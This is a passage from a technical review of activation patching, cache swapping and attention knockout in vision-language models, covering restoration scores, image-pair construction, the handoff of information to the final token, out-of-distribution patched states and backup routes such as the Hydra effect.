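For example, a researcher might ask a model "What colour is the man's shirt?" about two photographs of the same size, A showing a man in a yellow shirt and B showing a man in a blue one.

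1. Run the model on B, the donor, and store the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. Run it on A, the recipient, and record the probability of "Blue".
3. Run it on A again up to a chosen layer, then overwrite the states of chosen tokens with the stored states of the same tokens from B.
4. Let the remaining layers compute normally, and record the new probability of "Blue".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers or other tokens.

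The restoration score places the result between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{recipient}}}{p_{\text{donor}} - p_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the donor's answer. Suppose "Blue" has a probability of 0.02 for photograph A, 0.92 for photograph B and 0.65 after the patch. The score is (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70. A negative score means that the patch made "Blue" less likely, and a score above 1 means that it made "Blue" more likely than B itself does.

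Some researchers compare logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the logit of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. If "Yellow" and "Blue" share all the probability, the example scores 0.71 on this scale, almost the same as before. But a patch that raises "Blue" only from 0.02 to 0.10 scores 0.09 with probabilities and 0.27 with logits. A layer profile that uses logits will therefore show weak effects that are barely visible in one that uses probabilities.

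Some results follow from the architecture and are the same for every model. Replacing the states of all tokens after any layer gives a score of exactly 1 for the first word of the answer, because the rest of the computation is then the same as in the donor run. At the input, replacing all the vision tokens gives 1 and replacing the last position gives 0, because the text is the same in both runs. After the last layer, these scores are reversed. Every model must therefore show a shift from the vision tokens to the last position. Experiments are needed to find at what depth the shift happens, how abrupt it is, and whether the question tokens carry the information in between.

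Layer profiles also aren't directly comparable when they come from patching different kinds of state. A patched hidden state contains what all the layers so far have added, and the later layers build on it. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) patch the output of the attention block or the MLP in one layer, which is a much smaller part of the computation. Shi and colleagues swap the keys and values of the vision tokens in one layer, and in the next layer the text tokens attend to the original image again.

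### Building the pair

The simplest second image is a corrupted copy of the first. Wang and colleagues cite a tool from 2023 that traced BLIP, an earlier image-and-text model, by adding random noise to the whole image. More recently, *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* describes adding noise of three standard deviations to all the vision tokens at the input of the language model, which reduces accuracy to chance, and then restoring one component at a time from the clean run. This works for any question and needs no image editing. But a noisy image doesn't point to a different answer, so the experimenter can only test whether restoring a component brings back the right one. Noise can also inflate the apparent importance of some layers, as it did in Zhang and Nanda's text-only experiments.

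Masking part of the picture removes the evidence more selectively, but the hole it leaves is itself unusual. Wang and colleagues change the evidence instead. For "Is the shirt blue?", a language model rewrites the question with a different colour, one program outlines the shirt, and another repaints only that region. The researchers checked the edits by hand and discarded the roughly 10 percent that had failed or had altered something else. They kept only the pairs in which the model answered correctly for the original picture and differently for the edited one.

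The table shows how much each method disturbs a picture, measured by the average cosine similarity between the picture's CLIP features before and after the change. A similarity of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.

| Change to the picture | Colour questions | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Strongest Gaussian noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
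| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Editing only the relevant region | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Editing clearly disturbs the picture less than masking or heavy noise. The comparison with weak noise is less informative, because noise that barely changes the features may also leave the answers unchanged, leaving nothing to patch. A fairer test would use just enough noise to change as many answers as editing does. Wang and colleagues also don't compare the methods' layer profiles, so we don't know whether a cleaner image pair would change any conclusion about VLM layers.

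They patched LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA. They conclude that layers 0 to 5 process the image, layers 6 to 15 relate it to the text, and later layers focus on the question. Questions about objects depended on earlier layers (about 5 to 10) than questions about attributes and relations (about 9 to 15). At the last position, the most influential attention block came before the most influential MLP (layer 16 and layer 18 in LLaVA, layer 13 and layer 23 in InstructBLIP).

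The first of these conclusions can be true even though LLaVA-1.5-7B lost little in the skipping experiments of Palacios and colleagues, where the vision tokens bypassed its first six layers. Restoring an early output gives the edited run information about the original picture, which later layers can use. In a normal run the same information also arrives by other routes, so the model can do without that output. A successful patch therefore shows that a state is enough to shift the answer under the conditions of the test, but it doesn't show that the model depends on it.

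Yes-or-no questions can also make a patch that merely disturbs the model look like one that transfers the right information, because a model that stops answering "No" has to answer "Yes". Wang and colleagues report the average rise in the logit of the correct answer without dividing by the gap between the two runs. Pairs with a large gap therefore count for more in the average, which makes effect sizes hard to compare between objects and attributes.

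Synthetic scenes give the most control. An experimenter can draw three coloured squares, change only their order, and know exactly which vision tokens cover each square. The results then need to be tested separately on photographs. For questions whose answer is "left" or "right", Salazar and colleagues made pairs by flipping photographs horizontally, and kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly for both images. Accuracy was similar on the originals and the flipped copies. But a flip moves everything in the scene, so it suits swapping the states of the whole image better than swapping those of one object.

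### Swapping one layer of stored keys and values

Shi and colleagues used swaps to find out which layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B serve which visual ability. In one example, the first picture shows a cat holding a sign with the word "Language", and the second has a dog and the word "vision". When they swapped the vision tokens' cache entries at layer 24, the model still described a cat but read the sign as "vision". When they swapped the entries at layer 18, it described a dog but still read the sign as "Language".

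They then repeated the swap at each of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0, with a separate set of pairs for each ability.

| Ability | Pair of pictures | What counts as a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Computer-generated scenes with different numbers of an object | The model gives a different number | Peak of 87.4% near layer 12 |
| Grounding (locating an object) | The same object at two places on a clean background | The predicted box overlaps the object's box in the other picture by more than half | Peak of 100% at layer 18 |
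| Reading text | Two words on blank canvases | The text in the answer changes | Peak of 92.8% at layer 22 |
| Recognition | A photograph with the object and a blank canvas | The model answers "No" when asked whether the object is present | Highest in layers 0 to 10, with some effect in almost all layers |

The overlap in the second row is the shared area of the two boxes divided by the area they cover together.

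Shi and colleagues conclude that most visual abilities depend on two or three layers each, and that recognition comes first, followed by counting, grounding and reading. The peak for grounding is the strongest evidence. To score, the model has to give the location from the other picture, which it would rarely do by chance. At the peak it did so in every case, even though the other 27 layers still held the original.

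The criterion is weaker for counting and reading, where any change in the answer qualifies. If states from a scene with five cubes replace those from a scene with three and the model answers "four", the swap has changed the answer without transferring the number. Such errors could make up some of the 87.4 and 92.8 percent. Recording how often the new answer matches the other picture would separate them from successful transfers.

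Recognition is the only one of the four tests in which the swapped layer contains no rival object, just a blank canvas. This could by itself explain why recognition looks spread out across layers. For the model to answer "No", one blank layer has to outweigh all the layers that still show a cat. The photographs are also more cluttered than the plain backgrounds used for grounding and reading. The example with the sign suggests that a rival object gives a different result, since a swap at layer 18 alone turned the cat into a dog. Grounding also peaks at layer 18.

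These differences make the order of the four abilities uncertain. A better comparison would test all four on one set of pictures, such as scenes that differ in the animal, the number of cubes, the position of a ball and the word on a sign. The experimenter would ask a separate question about each of these features and count only the answers that match the picture the states came from. Reading probably does come late, because removing vision tokens from the last layers also damaged reading before the other abilities.

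The claim that each ability occupies two or three layers is also doubtful. For a later training experiment, Shi and colleagues selected every layer where swapping had changed any counts. For this model, the selected layers start at 10 and include 20 to 23. In their introduction, they place counting in layers 14 to 16, not near layer 12. They give no error bars, so it is hard to tell how sharp the peak is.

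Shi and colleagues also briefly report that removing the vision tokens from a single layer often changed the answers too little to be useful. A layer that the model can do without may therefore still determine the answer when it holds a different picture. In reading, for example, the other layers can supply the word when layer 22 has no image, but a false word at layer 22 usually overrides them. Swapping measures how much influence a layer can have, while removal measures how much the model loses without it.

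### Which tokens carry the answer

An experimenter can also keep the layer fixed and vary which tokens to patch. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) paired pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, with ordinary versions. They put states from the ordinary picture into the run on the altered one and counted how many answers switched from the colour in the altered picture to the usual colour. They patched each model at one layer, chosen with the logit lens, on 100 colour examples. The table gives the counts.

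| Model | All tokens patched | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Replacing every state, at any layer, forces the model to begin its answer as it does for the ordinary picture. The first column, which ranges from 60 to 84 across nine models, therefore can't give causal support for the layers Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had identified, though they present it as doing so. The numbers stay below 100 because the model had sometimes already called the blue banana yellow before the swap, and perhaps because it sometimes used another word for the ordinary one. The column is useful as a ceiling for the other two.

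In LLaVA-1.5-7B and the largest Qwen model, patching the image tokens alone reaches the ceiling, so at the tested layer they still hold all the information needed for the answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it falls 25 answers short, although patching the text tokens alone switches none. Some of the colour information had probably already reached the text tokens by that layer. Patching only the image tokens leaves "blue" in the text tokens, and patching only the text tokens lets them pick up "blue" again from the image tokens in the next layer. Adding up the effects of separate patches would therefore entirely miss the contribution of the colour information in the text tokens.

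In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) divided the image itself. Their pictures show three coloured squares in a row or a column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of another. Qwen2-VL-7B turns each picture into a 12 × 12 grid of vision tokens, and each square covers 2 × 2 of them.

The aim is to move information about order without moving colour. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and a second picture has them the other way round. The experimenter takes the red square's states from the right of the second picture and puts them on the left of the original, then takes the blue square's states from the left of the second picture and puts them on the right of the original. The colours stay where they were. But if the red square's states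 also record that it was on the right, the model should treat it as the right-hand square and give the wrong colour.

Patching only the tokens of the squares did not reliably change the answer at any layer. Patching the squares together with strips of background, each four tokens wide, changed it at the input and in every layer up to about 24 of 28. Cui and colleagues conclude that the order of the objects comes mainly from the image encoder, which stores it across the background as well as in the objects. Small classifiers trained to read position from the squares gave a similar result when applied to the background, where their predictions formed strips around each object.

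If the strips run the full height of the grid, the two strips contain 96 of the 144 vision tokens, while the two squares contain only eight. Patching the strips is therefore close to replacing the whole picture, and it would be useful to know whether patching only the background, without the squares, would also work. The failure of the smaller patch still matters, because an experimenter who patched only the objects would have concluded that no layer's vision tokens carry the objects' order.

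A further experiment by Cui and colleagues shows that this failure depends on the state of the rest of the image. They removed the encoder's information about order by replacing each square's states with those of a square of the same colour that had stood alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's states with those from an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Patching only the squares in layers 11 to 20 then did change the answer. They infer that the language model builds its own record of the order on the object tokens, and that this record is normally secondary.

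To test the idea on photographs, they took the directions their classifiers had learned and strengthened them in all vision tokens. This corrected 54.5 percent of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial errors and 40.2 percent of Gemma-3-4B's, compared with 13.1 and 9.6 percent for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each picture, which makes success more likely, but the random directions are a reasonable control, and the gains persisted when they used other examples to set a fixed strength.

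### The handoff to the final token

Cui and colleagues also patched the last position of the prompt, using a pair that differed in both the colours and the direction in the question. If the original answer is the red square on the left, and the donor's answer is a black square in the third position, the patch can leave "red", produce "black", or produce the colour of the third square in the original picture. The last outcome would mean the patch had transferred a position, not a colour.

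In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching layers 0 to 19 did not change the answer. Patching layers 20 to 22 made the model name the square in the donor's position, and patching from layer 23 onward made it give the donor's colour. So the last token position first holds which square to look at, and then that square's colour. A pair that differed only in the final answer could not have distinguished these stages.

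This helps to explain why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues switched only 0 to 1 percent of answers when they patched the last token alone. They concluded that this method, which is standard in text-only research, doesn't suit VLMs, but they tested only one depth per model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the picture's colour overtook the usual colour in their logit-lens readings at layer 19.8 on average. If they patched at that layer or an earlier one, Cui and colleagues' results for the same model would predict almost no effect. The last token may well have determined the answer a few layers later.

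Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, followed the shift through all layers of three models. They asked each model whether a picture and a user's prompt were safe together, with "Yes" for safe and "No" for unsafe. For example, they paired the question "Can I cross the light now?" with two pictures that required opposite verdicts. They patched either the vision tokens of the edited region, the most important word in the prompt, or the final token.

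Patching the edited region moved the verdict in earlier layers, but this effect fell to almost nothing before patching the final token began to have an effect. The handoff layer is the first layer at which patching the final token's state from the safe run into the unsafe run gives an average restoration score above 0.5. The table shows the results for image pairs, with layers numbered from 0. The "readable" layer is the first at which a simple linear score of the final token predicted the model's verdict with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 (chance is 0.5).

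| Model | Layers | Pairs patched | Readable from | Handoff layer | Score one layer earlier | Score at the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 25 | 40 | 44 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 25 | 20 | 26 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

A shift to the final token has to happen somewhere, so the finding is that it happens late and quite abruptly, at 55 to 70 percent of the depth. In two of the models, the verdict could be read several layers before patching the final token could change it. A researcher who relied on the linear score would have placed Gemma's decision too early.

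In a second set of pairs, the picture stayed the same and one word of the prompt changed, as in "Should I stop?" and "Should I go?". The handoff layers were 45, 19 and 26, almost the same as when the picture changed. This suggests that the handoff has more to do with forming a verdict than with processing an image, although the comparison isn't perfect because the two sets used different instructions.

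Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found further support for this when they averaged the difference between safe and unsafe states over the other pairs and added the average to the final token's state. This shifted the verdict in about the same layers as a patch from the matching picture. The late state therefore contains a general component for "safe" or "unsafe" that doesn't depend on the particular traffic light or swimming place.

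It is less clear what happens between the image and the final token. Patching the important word had little effect, but the researchers point out that the information may be spread over several question tokens. They would have to patch the whole question at once to rule this out. The result is also consistent with Neo and colleagues' account, in which the last position gets information directly from the image.

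The samples are small, and the score can be unstable. A pair qualifies if the model gives "safe" a probability above one half for the safe picture and below one half for the unsafe one, however small the gap. If the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, a patch that raised the lower one to 0.79 would score 15. One such pair among InternVL3's 15 pairs would add 1 to the average. Requiring a minimum gap, such as 0.2, or using the median instead of the mean would remove this risk.

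The early scores for the edited region were generally below 1, partly because the differences extend beyond that region. In 46 of the 60 image pairs, the editing software had also changed pixels elsewhere, and the encoder spreads information beyond the region even when the pixels outside it match. Cui and colleagues' experiment with strips also gave reason to expect that the region alone would not restore the verdict completely.

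### States that no single picture would produce

Patching is less disruptive than noise or zeroing in that each patched vision token has a hidden state the model produced at the same layer for a real picture. But the combination of states may be one that no picture could produce. For example, after a patch in the middle of the model, the vision tokens represent a blue shirt, while the question tokens already contain information about a yellow one.

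Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* why mixtures tend to leave the normal range. Suppose states have two coordinates and all natural states lie in a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$, which are both on the disc's edge, gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from zero. They prove that enough such mixing will produce states outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates, where every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the other.

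The proof is about mixing coordinates within one vector. It also applies to swapped tokens if we join the states of all tokens into one long vector, since replacing a token then replaces some of that vector's coordinates. The region would be a box only if any state of the image could occur with any state of the question. That is nearly true at the input, where the question's states don't yet depend on the image, but becomes less true as they take in image information. The conflict within a patched run therefore changes with depth, and part of a layer profile may reflect how the model resolves contradictions that never arise in ordinary use.

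Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in three other common interventions, which change a state along an average direction, through a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits states into separate features), or within a learned subspace. In all three, the altered states were further from natural states than natural states are from one another. They did not test whole-state swaps or VLMs, so we don't know how far a typical image patch strays.

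A patched state outside the normal range does not always cause a problem. If a later layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. In the cases they call pernicious, the altered state activates a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. The model may then give the answer the experimenter predicted, but through a mechanism unrelated to how it usually works. Or the patch may change behaviour that the test doesn't cover. For example, a patched model might correctly switch to "Blue" for the shirt but also start to misname the trousers.

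Swapping a single layer's cache entries creates a different mismatch. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, text tokens read one picture's states at layer 11, another's at layer 12 and the first's again at layer 13. Ghosh and colleagues found that captions get barely worse when text tokens read vision states from the wrong depth, so a mismatch in depth alone may not be a serious problem, but those states came from the same picture. Cui and colleagues' test without the encoder's order information has a similar weakness, because no picture would give three squares that all seem to be alone in the middle. The language model may build its own record of the order partly in response to this strange input.

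In the study of safety verdicts, adding the average difference sometimes gave scores above 1, particularly in InternVL3-8B, which means the altered state produced a more confident verdict than the matching picture did. The altered state may have moved past the normal range, although an average taken from clearer examples would also produce such scores.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that rate the quality of text, includes an automatic check. It records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal states and measures how far a patched state $a$ lies from them:

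$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

The software labels a state divergent if $D$ is above 2, and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. Both rules would cause problems in a VLM. For normally distributed states with $d$ dimensions, $D$ is typically about $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaVA-1.5-7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden states. A limit of 2 would therefore flag almost every natural state unless the experimenter rescaled the distance. A patch that transfers real information should also have a large effect, so the size of the effect can't show that something went wrong.

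A second donor with the same answer would make a more direct control. The experimenter would patch photograph A with states from a photograph of a different man in an equally yellow shirt. If the model still answers "Yellow", mixing two pictures at that layer does little harm, and a switch to "Blue" with the original donor very probably reflects the colour. If "Yellow" becomes much less likely, some of the effect comes from the mixture. Shi and colleagues' counting experiment would benefit most from this control, because any new number counts as a success there. They could swap in a scene with the same number of cubes in different places and see how often the count still changes.

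## Backup routes that hide the effect of an intervention

When an experimenter removes information from one part of a model, other parts can still supply it, as the swapping experiments of Shi and colleagues suggested. A backup route is a path that carries the answer when the usual path is blocked, and it can make an important path look unnecessary. Much of what researchers know about backup routes comes from text-only models.

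### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a text-only model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each attention block's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the block's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer while everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the block's output with its output from a different prompt and let all later layers recompute.

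In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a block's output had a smaller total effect than the block's direct effect on the answer. We would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the replacement removes the block's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. But when they ablated the attention block in layer 18, the block in layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an earlier attention block had stopped raising it. In the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a block that adds 2.0 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6.

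An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

They describe self-repair with a small equation:

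$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the information in the prompt, $x$ is the component under test, and $f$ is the reaction of the rest of the model. In this version, $x = u$ normally, and the backup $f$ adds nothing until something fails. If an experimenter sets $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies $u$ and the output stays the same.

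Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no such switch is needed. They asked four text-only models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees. A setting of $\lambda = 1$ keeps the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the signal for the opposite verdict. They describe the contribution of a later unit $r$ as

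$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, and the contributions of 68 changed steadily with $\lambda$. A backup that switched on after a failure would have stayed flat and then risen at some point. Fifty-two of the 68 had a negative slope $\gamma_r$, so their contribution to the verdict grew as the signal weakened. In a normal run these units partly cancel that signal, and an ablation removes what they were cancelling. These proportions don't describe whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false".

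Whole layers can behave in a similar way. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of text-only models, each layer partly reverses the update of the layer before it. The size of the correction depends on the size of that update. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, so the output may change less than the removed layer's update would suggest.

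### Use, necessity and sufficiency

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares backup behaviour with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Suzy's throw caused the damage but wasn't necessary for it.

For a path in a VLM, this means asking three separate questions.

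| Question | Test | Result that suggests "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this path in a normal run? | Put information from another picture on the path | The answer changes to fit the other picture |
| Is this path necessary? | Block it and leave the others open | The model loses the answer |
| Is another path sufficient? | Leave the right information only on the other path | The model keeps the answer |

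Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare backups to an OR gate, which is on if either or both of its inputs are on. Switching off one input has no effect while the other is on, but when both are off, switching on either one turns the gate on. A researcher who only removes components one at a time could therefore miss both inputs, but would find both by restoring each one separately in a corrupted run where both are off.

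### Three tests on the same model

Salazar and colleagues applied all three tests to Qwen3-VL-4B. Their synthetic pictures show coloured shapes on a white background, with 400 pictures for each of three tasks. The tasks are to name a shape (recognition), give its position in the picture (location), and give its position relative to a second shape in the centre (relations). The natural-image sets contain 146 photographs for recognition, 3,407 questions about location and 1,846 about relations. The recognition questions, including the opening "It is a", come from Neo and colleagues. The results below are for prompts that did not list the possible answers.

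To test use, they ran the model on one picture and replaced the states of the question tokens in every layer with those from a picture that required a different answer. The vision tokens still represented the first picture, so the answer showed whether the model relied on them or on the question tokens. To test necessity, they blocked one set of attention edges at a time in all layers. To test sufficiency, they showed the model random noise instead of the picture and inserted the question states from a normal run on the real picture. This test used only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

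In the table, the knockout columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points, and the other columns give percentages of answers.

| Pictures and task | Answer follows the image, not the swapped question states | Block image → last position | Block image → question | Block question → last position | Correct with a noise image and the original question states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, recognition | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
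| Synthetic, relations | 2.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Synthetic, location | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Natural, recognition | 96.7 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9 |
| Natural, relations | 8.6 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9 |
| Natural, location | 10.1 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8 |

In the natural recognition test, 59 of 61 answers followed the image. Patching single layers gave the same result, and the question tokens had no visible effect at any depth. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the last position gets the object's identity directly from the vision tokens. For questions about relations in photographs, 91.4 percent of answers followed the question tokens. The layer profiles show this information moving from the vision tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers and later to the last position. Answers about location followed the image in the synthetic pictures but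 mostly followed the question tokens in photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene, the model may first have to find the object.

For recognition, the knockouts alone would suggest that the model doesn't need the path that patching identified. Cutting the last position off from the image raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or two photographs out of 146. The two methods agree better for relations. Cutting the question off from the image lowered accuracy from 85.1 to 50.2 percent. The model gets 26.4 percent with a black image, so this cut removed about 59 percent of the accuracy that the image adds.

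The noise test helps explain the recognition result. With no usable picture, the model still answered 81.9 percent of natural recognition questions correctly from the question states alone, and it scored higher on every other task. These states came from a normal run, so the question tokens had already collected the object's identity before anyone blocked a path, and the model didn't need to send that information along a new route afterward.

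### Why the results are compatible

An invented example shows how one model can produce all these results without any component switching on. Suppose the model must choose between "dog" and "cat" for a photograph of a dog. The direct path adds 6 to the logit difference in favour of "dog", and the path through the question tokens adds 3. If either path instead carries information from a photograph of a cat, its contribution becomes negative.

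| Run | Direct path | Question tokens | Total | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0.9999 |
| Question states from the cat photograph | 6 | −3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Last position blocked from the image | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Question blocked from the image | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Noise image, question states from the dog photograph | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Last position blocked from the dog only | −4 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |

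When the two sources disagree, the answer follows the direct path. But neither path is necessary, and the question tokens are enough on their own. This matches the pattern for recognition. For relations, the question tokens would have to contribute more and the direct path much less, so that the model often failed without the question tokens.

The synthetic relations suggest that backup can also work in the other direction. The answer followed the question tokens in 98 percent of cases, yet blocking the question from the image caused a drop of only 10.5 points. Another path, perhaps the direct one, must have supplied most of the missing information.

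Attention knockout can itself strengthen a backup route. Suppose the last position normally gives 0.30 of its attention to the image and 0.20 to the question. Blocking the image raises the question's share to about 0.29, because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. The question tokens then have more influence, even though their states are unchanged.

The last row of the table may explain why knockouts led earlier studies to opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues blocked the last position from the whole image and saw almost no effect, as we would expect if the question tokens can supply the answer. This result therefore does not show that the model normally ignores the direct path. Neo and colleagues blocked only the object and its surroundings, so the background that remained visible may have favoured a wrong answer, as in that row. The noise test gives some support for this idea,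 because accuracy on natural recognition rose from 81.9 to 91.7 percent when a plain black or white image replaced the noise. Even a meaningless picture can therefore interfere with the question tokens.

Salazar and colleagues also attribute such conflicts to the interventions. They note that earlier studies described the same or similar tasks as direct or text-mediated depending on which intervention they used. However, both earlier studies used LLaVA-1.5, and the results for that model are harder to explain.

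### A path that patching misses

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching again showed no role for the question tokens in recognising shapes. But blocking their access to the image lowered accuracy from 100 to 24.5 percent, the same score as without an image. Blocking the last position's access to the image lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Adding up the two contributions cannot explain this, because if the direct path outweighs the question tokens when they contradict it, it should also determine the answer when they contribute nothing. The knockout must therefore have removed something that patching left in place. A patch replaces only what differs between two pictures, while a knockout also removes what they have in common, such as a sign that an image is present or the usual pattern of attention in the question. The apologies that Kaduri and colleagues got from InternVL2-76B suggest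 that losing such shared information can do a lot of damage.

A path can therefore be necessary even if patching finds no effect. An experimenter could test this explanation in LLaVA by giving the question tokens states from a run on an unrelated photograph and blocking them from reading the current one. If accuracy stayed high, the model would need normal question states but not information about this particular shape. The all-layer patching comes close to this test, but Salazar and colleagues report its detailed percentages only for the Qwen3-VL models.

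### How well the two paths are separated

The label "direct" covers more than attention from the last position to the vision tokens. Salazar and colleagues patched or blocked the question but not the chat template's special tokens, which include the markers between the question and the answer. In the patching test, the image information used for an answer may therefore have passed through these markers.

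The last knockout column gives good evidence that the markers carry information. This cut also removes the last position's access to the question's words, yet accuracy on natural relations fell by only 1.5 points. A model cannot reliably say where a cup is relative to a plate without knowing which object the question asks about, so the question must have reached the last position some other way. Salazar and colleagues mention the special tokens as one possibility and the direct path as another. The direct path alone seems unlikely to be the explanation, because it was also open when they blocked the question from the image, and accuracy then fell by 34.9 points.

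Patching and knockout also used somewhat different questions. For natural relations and location, the patching pairs were mirrored photographs with the answers "left" and "right", while the knockouts included answers such as "above" and "behind". The task averages hide some variation. In natural relations, blocking the last position's access to the image lowered the score by 1.5 points on average but by 9.6 points on one set of computer-generated scenes, so the remaining paths did not fully replace the blocked one for those scenes.

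### Scores that hide a change

For prompts without listed options, Salazar and colleagues considered only a fixed set of answers and took the highest-ranked one. In the synthetic location task, the set was "top", "bottom", "left" and "right". Their noise test gave 100 percent accuracy on this task but a restoration score of only 0.08. In 399 of 400 cases, the model's top word overall was "center". The question states contained enough information to rank the four directions correctly, but the model would not have given a user the right answer.

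Even with the intact picture, the model's top word was "center" for 184 of the 400 pictures. Accuracy was still 100 percent because the scoring compared only the four permitted answers. Many of these 184 pictures probably showed a shape at the top or bottom, halfway between left and right. A knockout could change the model's top word without changing the order of the four permitted answers, so the zeros for this task may hide real effects.

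The restoration score can also hide a contribution, because it uses probabilities. In the invented example, the question tokens supply a third of the normal logit difference, but swapping in their states from the cat photograph gives a restoration score of only about 0.05. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason.

The patching test is therefore strong evidence that the direct path or the markers dominate recognition when the sources conflict. It doesn't establish Salazar and colleagues' conclusion that recognition relies on them entirely, because in a normal run the two sources agree and both may contribute. Reporting logit differences for the same patches would show how much the question tokens add.

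### What an unchanged answer allows us to conclude

If blocking a path leaves accuracy unchanged, the model can answer those questions correctly about as often without it, as long as the other paths stay open. The path may still carry information, and the model may normally use it. The test can also miss small effects. With 146 photographs, one changed answer moves accuracy by 0.7 points, and gains on some photographs can cancel losses on others.

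A partial effect can look like no effect when the score counts only changed answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined attention heads that favour an answer based on prior knowledge over what the picture shows. Removing 21 of these heads together from Qwen-VL 7B changed some answers, but in 85.5 percent of those cases, removing any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B, where one head accounted for most of the effect, the figure was 35.3 percent. Removing individual heads still reduced the logit margin of the prior-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but in those cases the reduction was too small to change the answer.

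To find a backup, an experimenter can block two paths both separately and together. If $S_0$ is the normal accuracy, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the accuracies with one path blocked, and $S_{AB}$ is the accuracy with both blocked, the extra loss from blocking them together is

$$R = (S_0 - S_{AB}) - (S_0 - S_A) - (S_0 - S_B) = S_A + S_B - S_0 - S_{AB}$$

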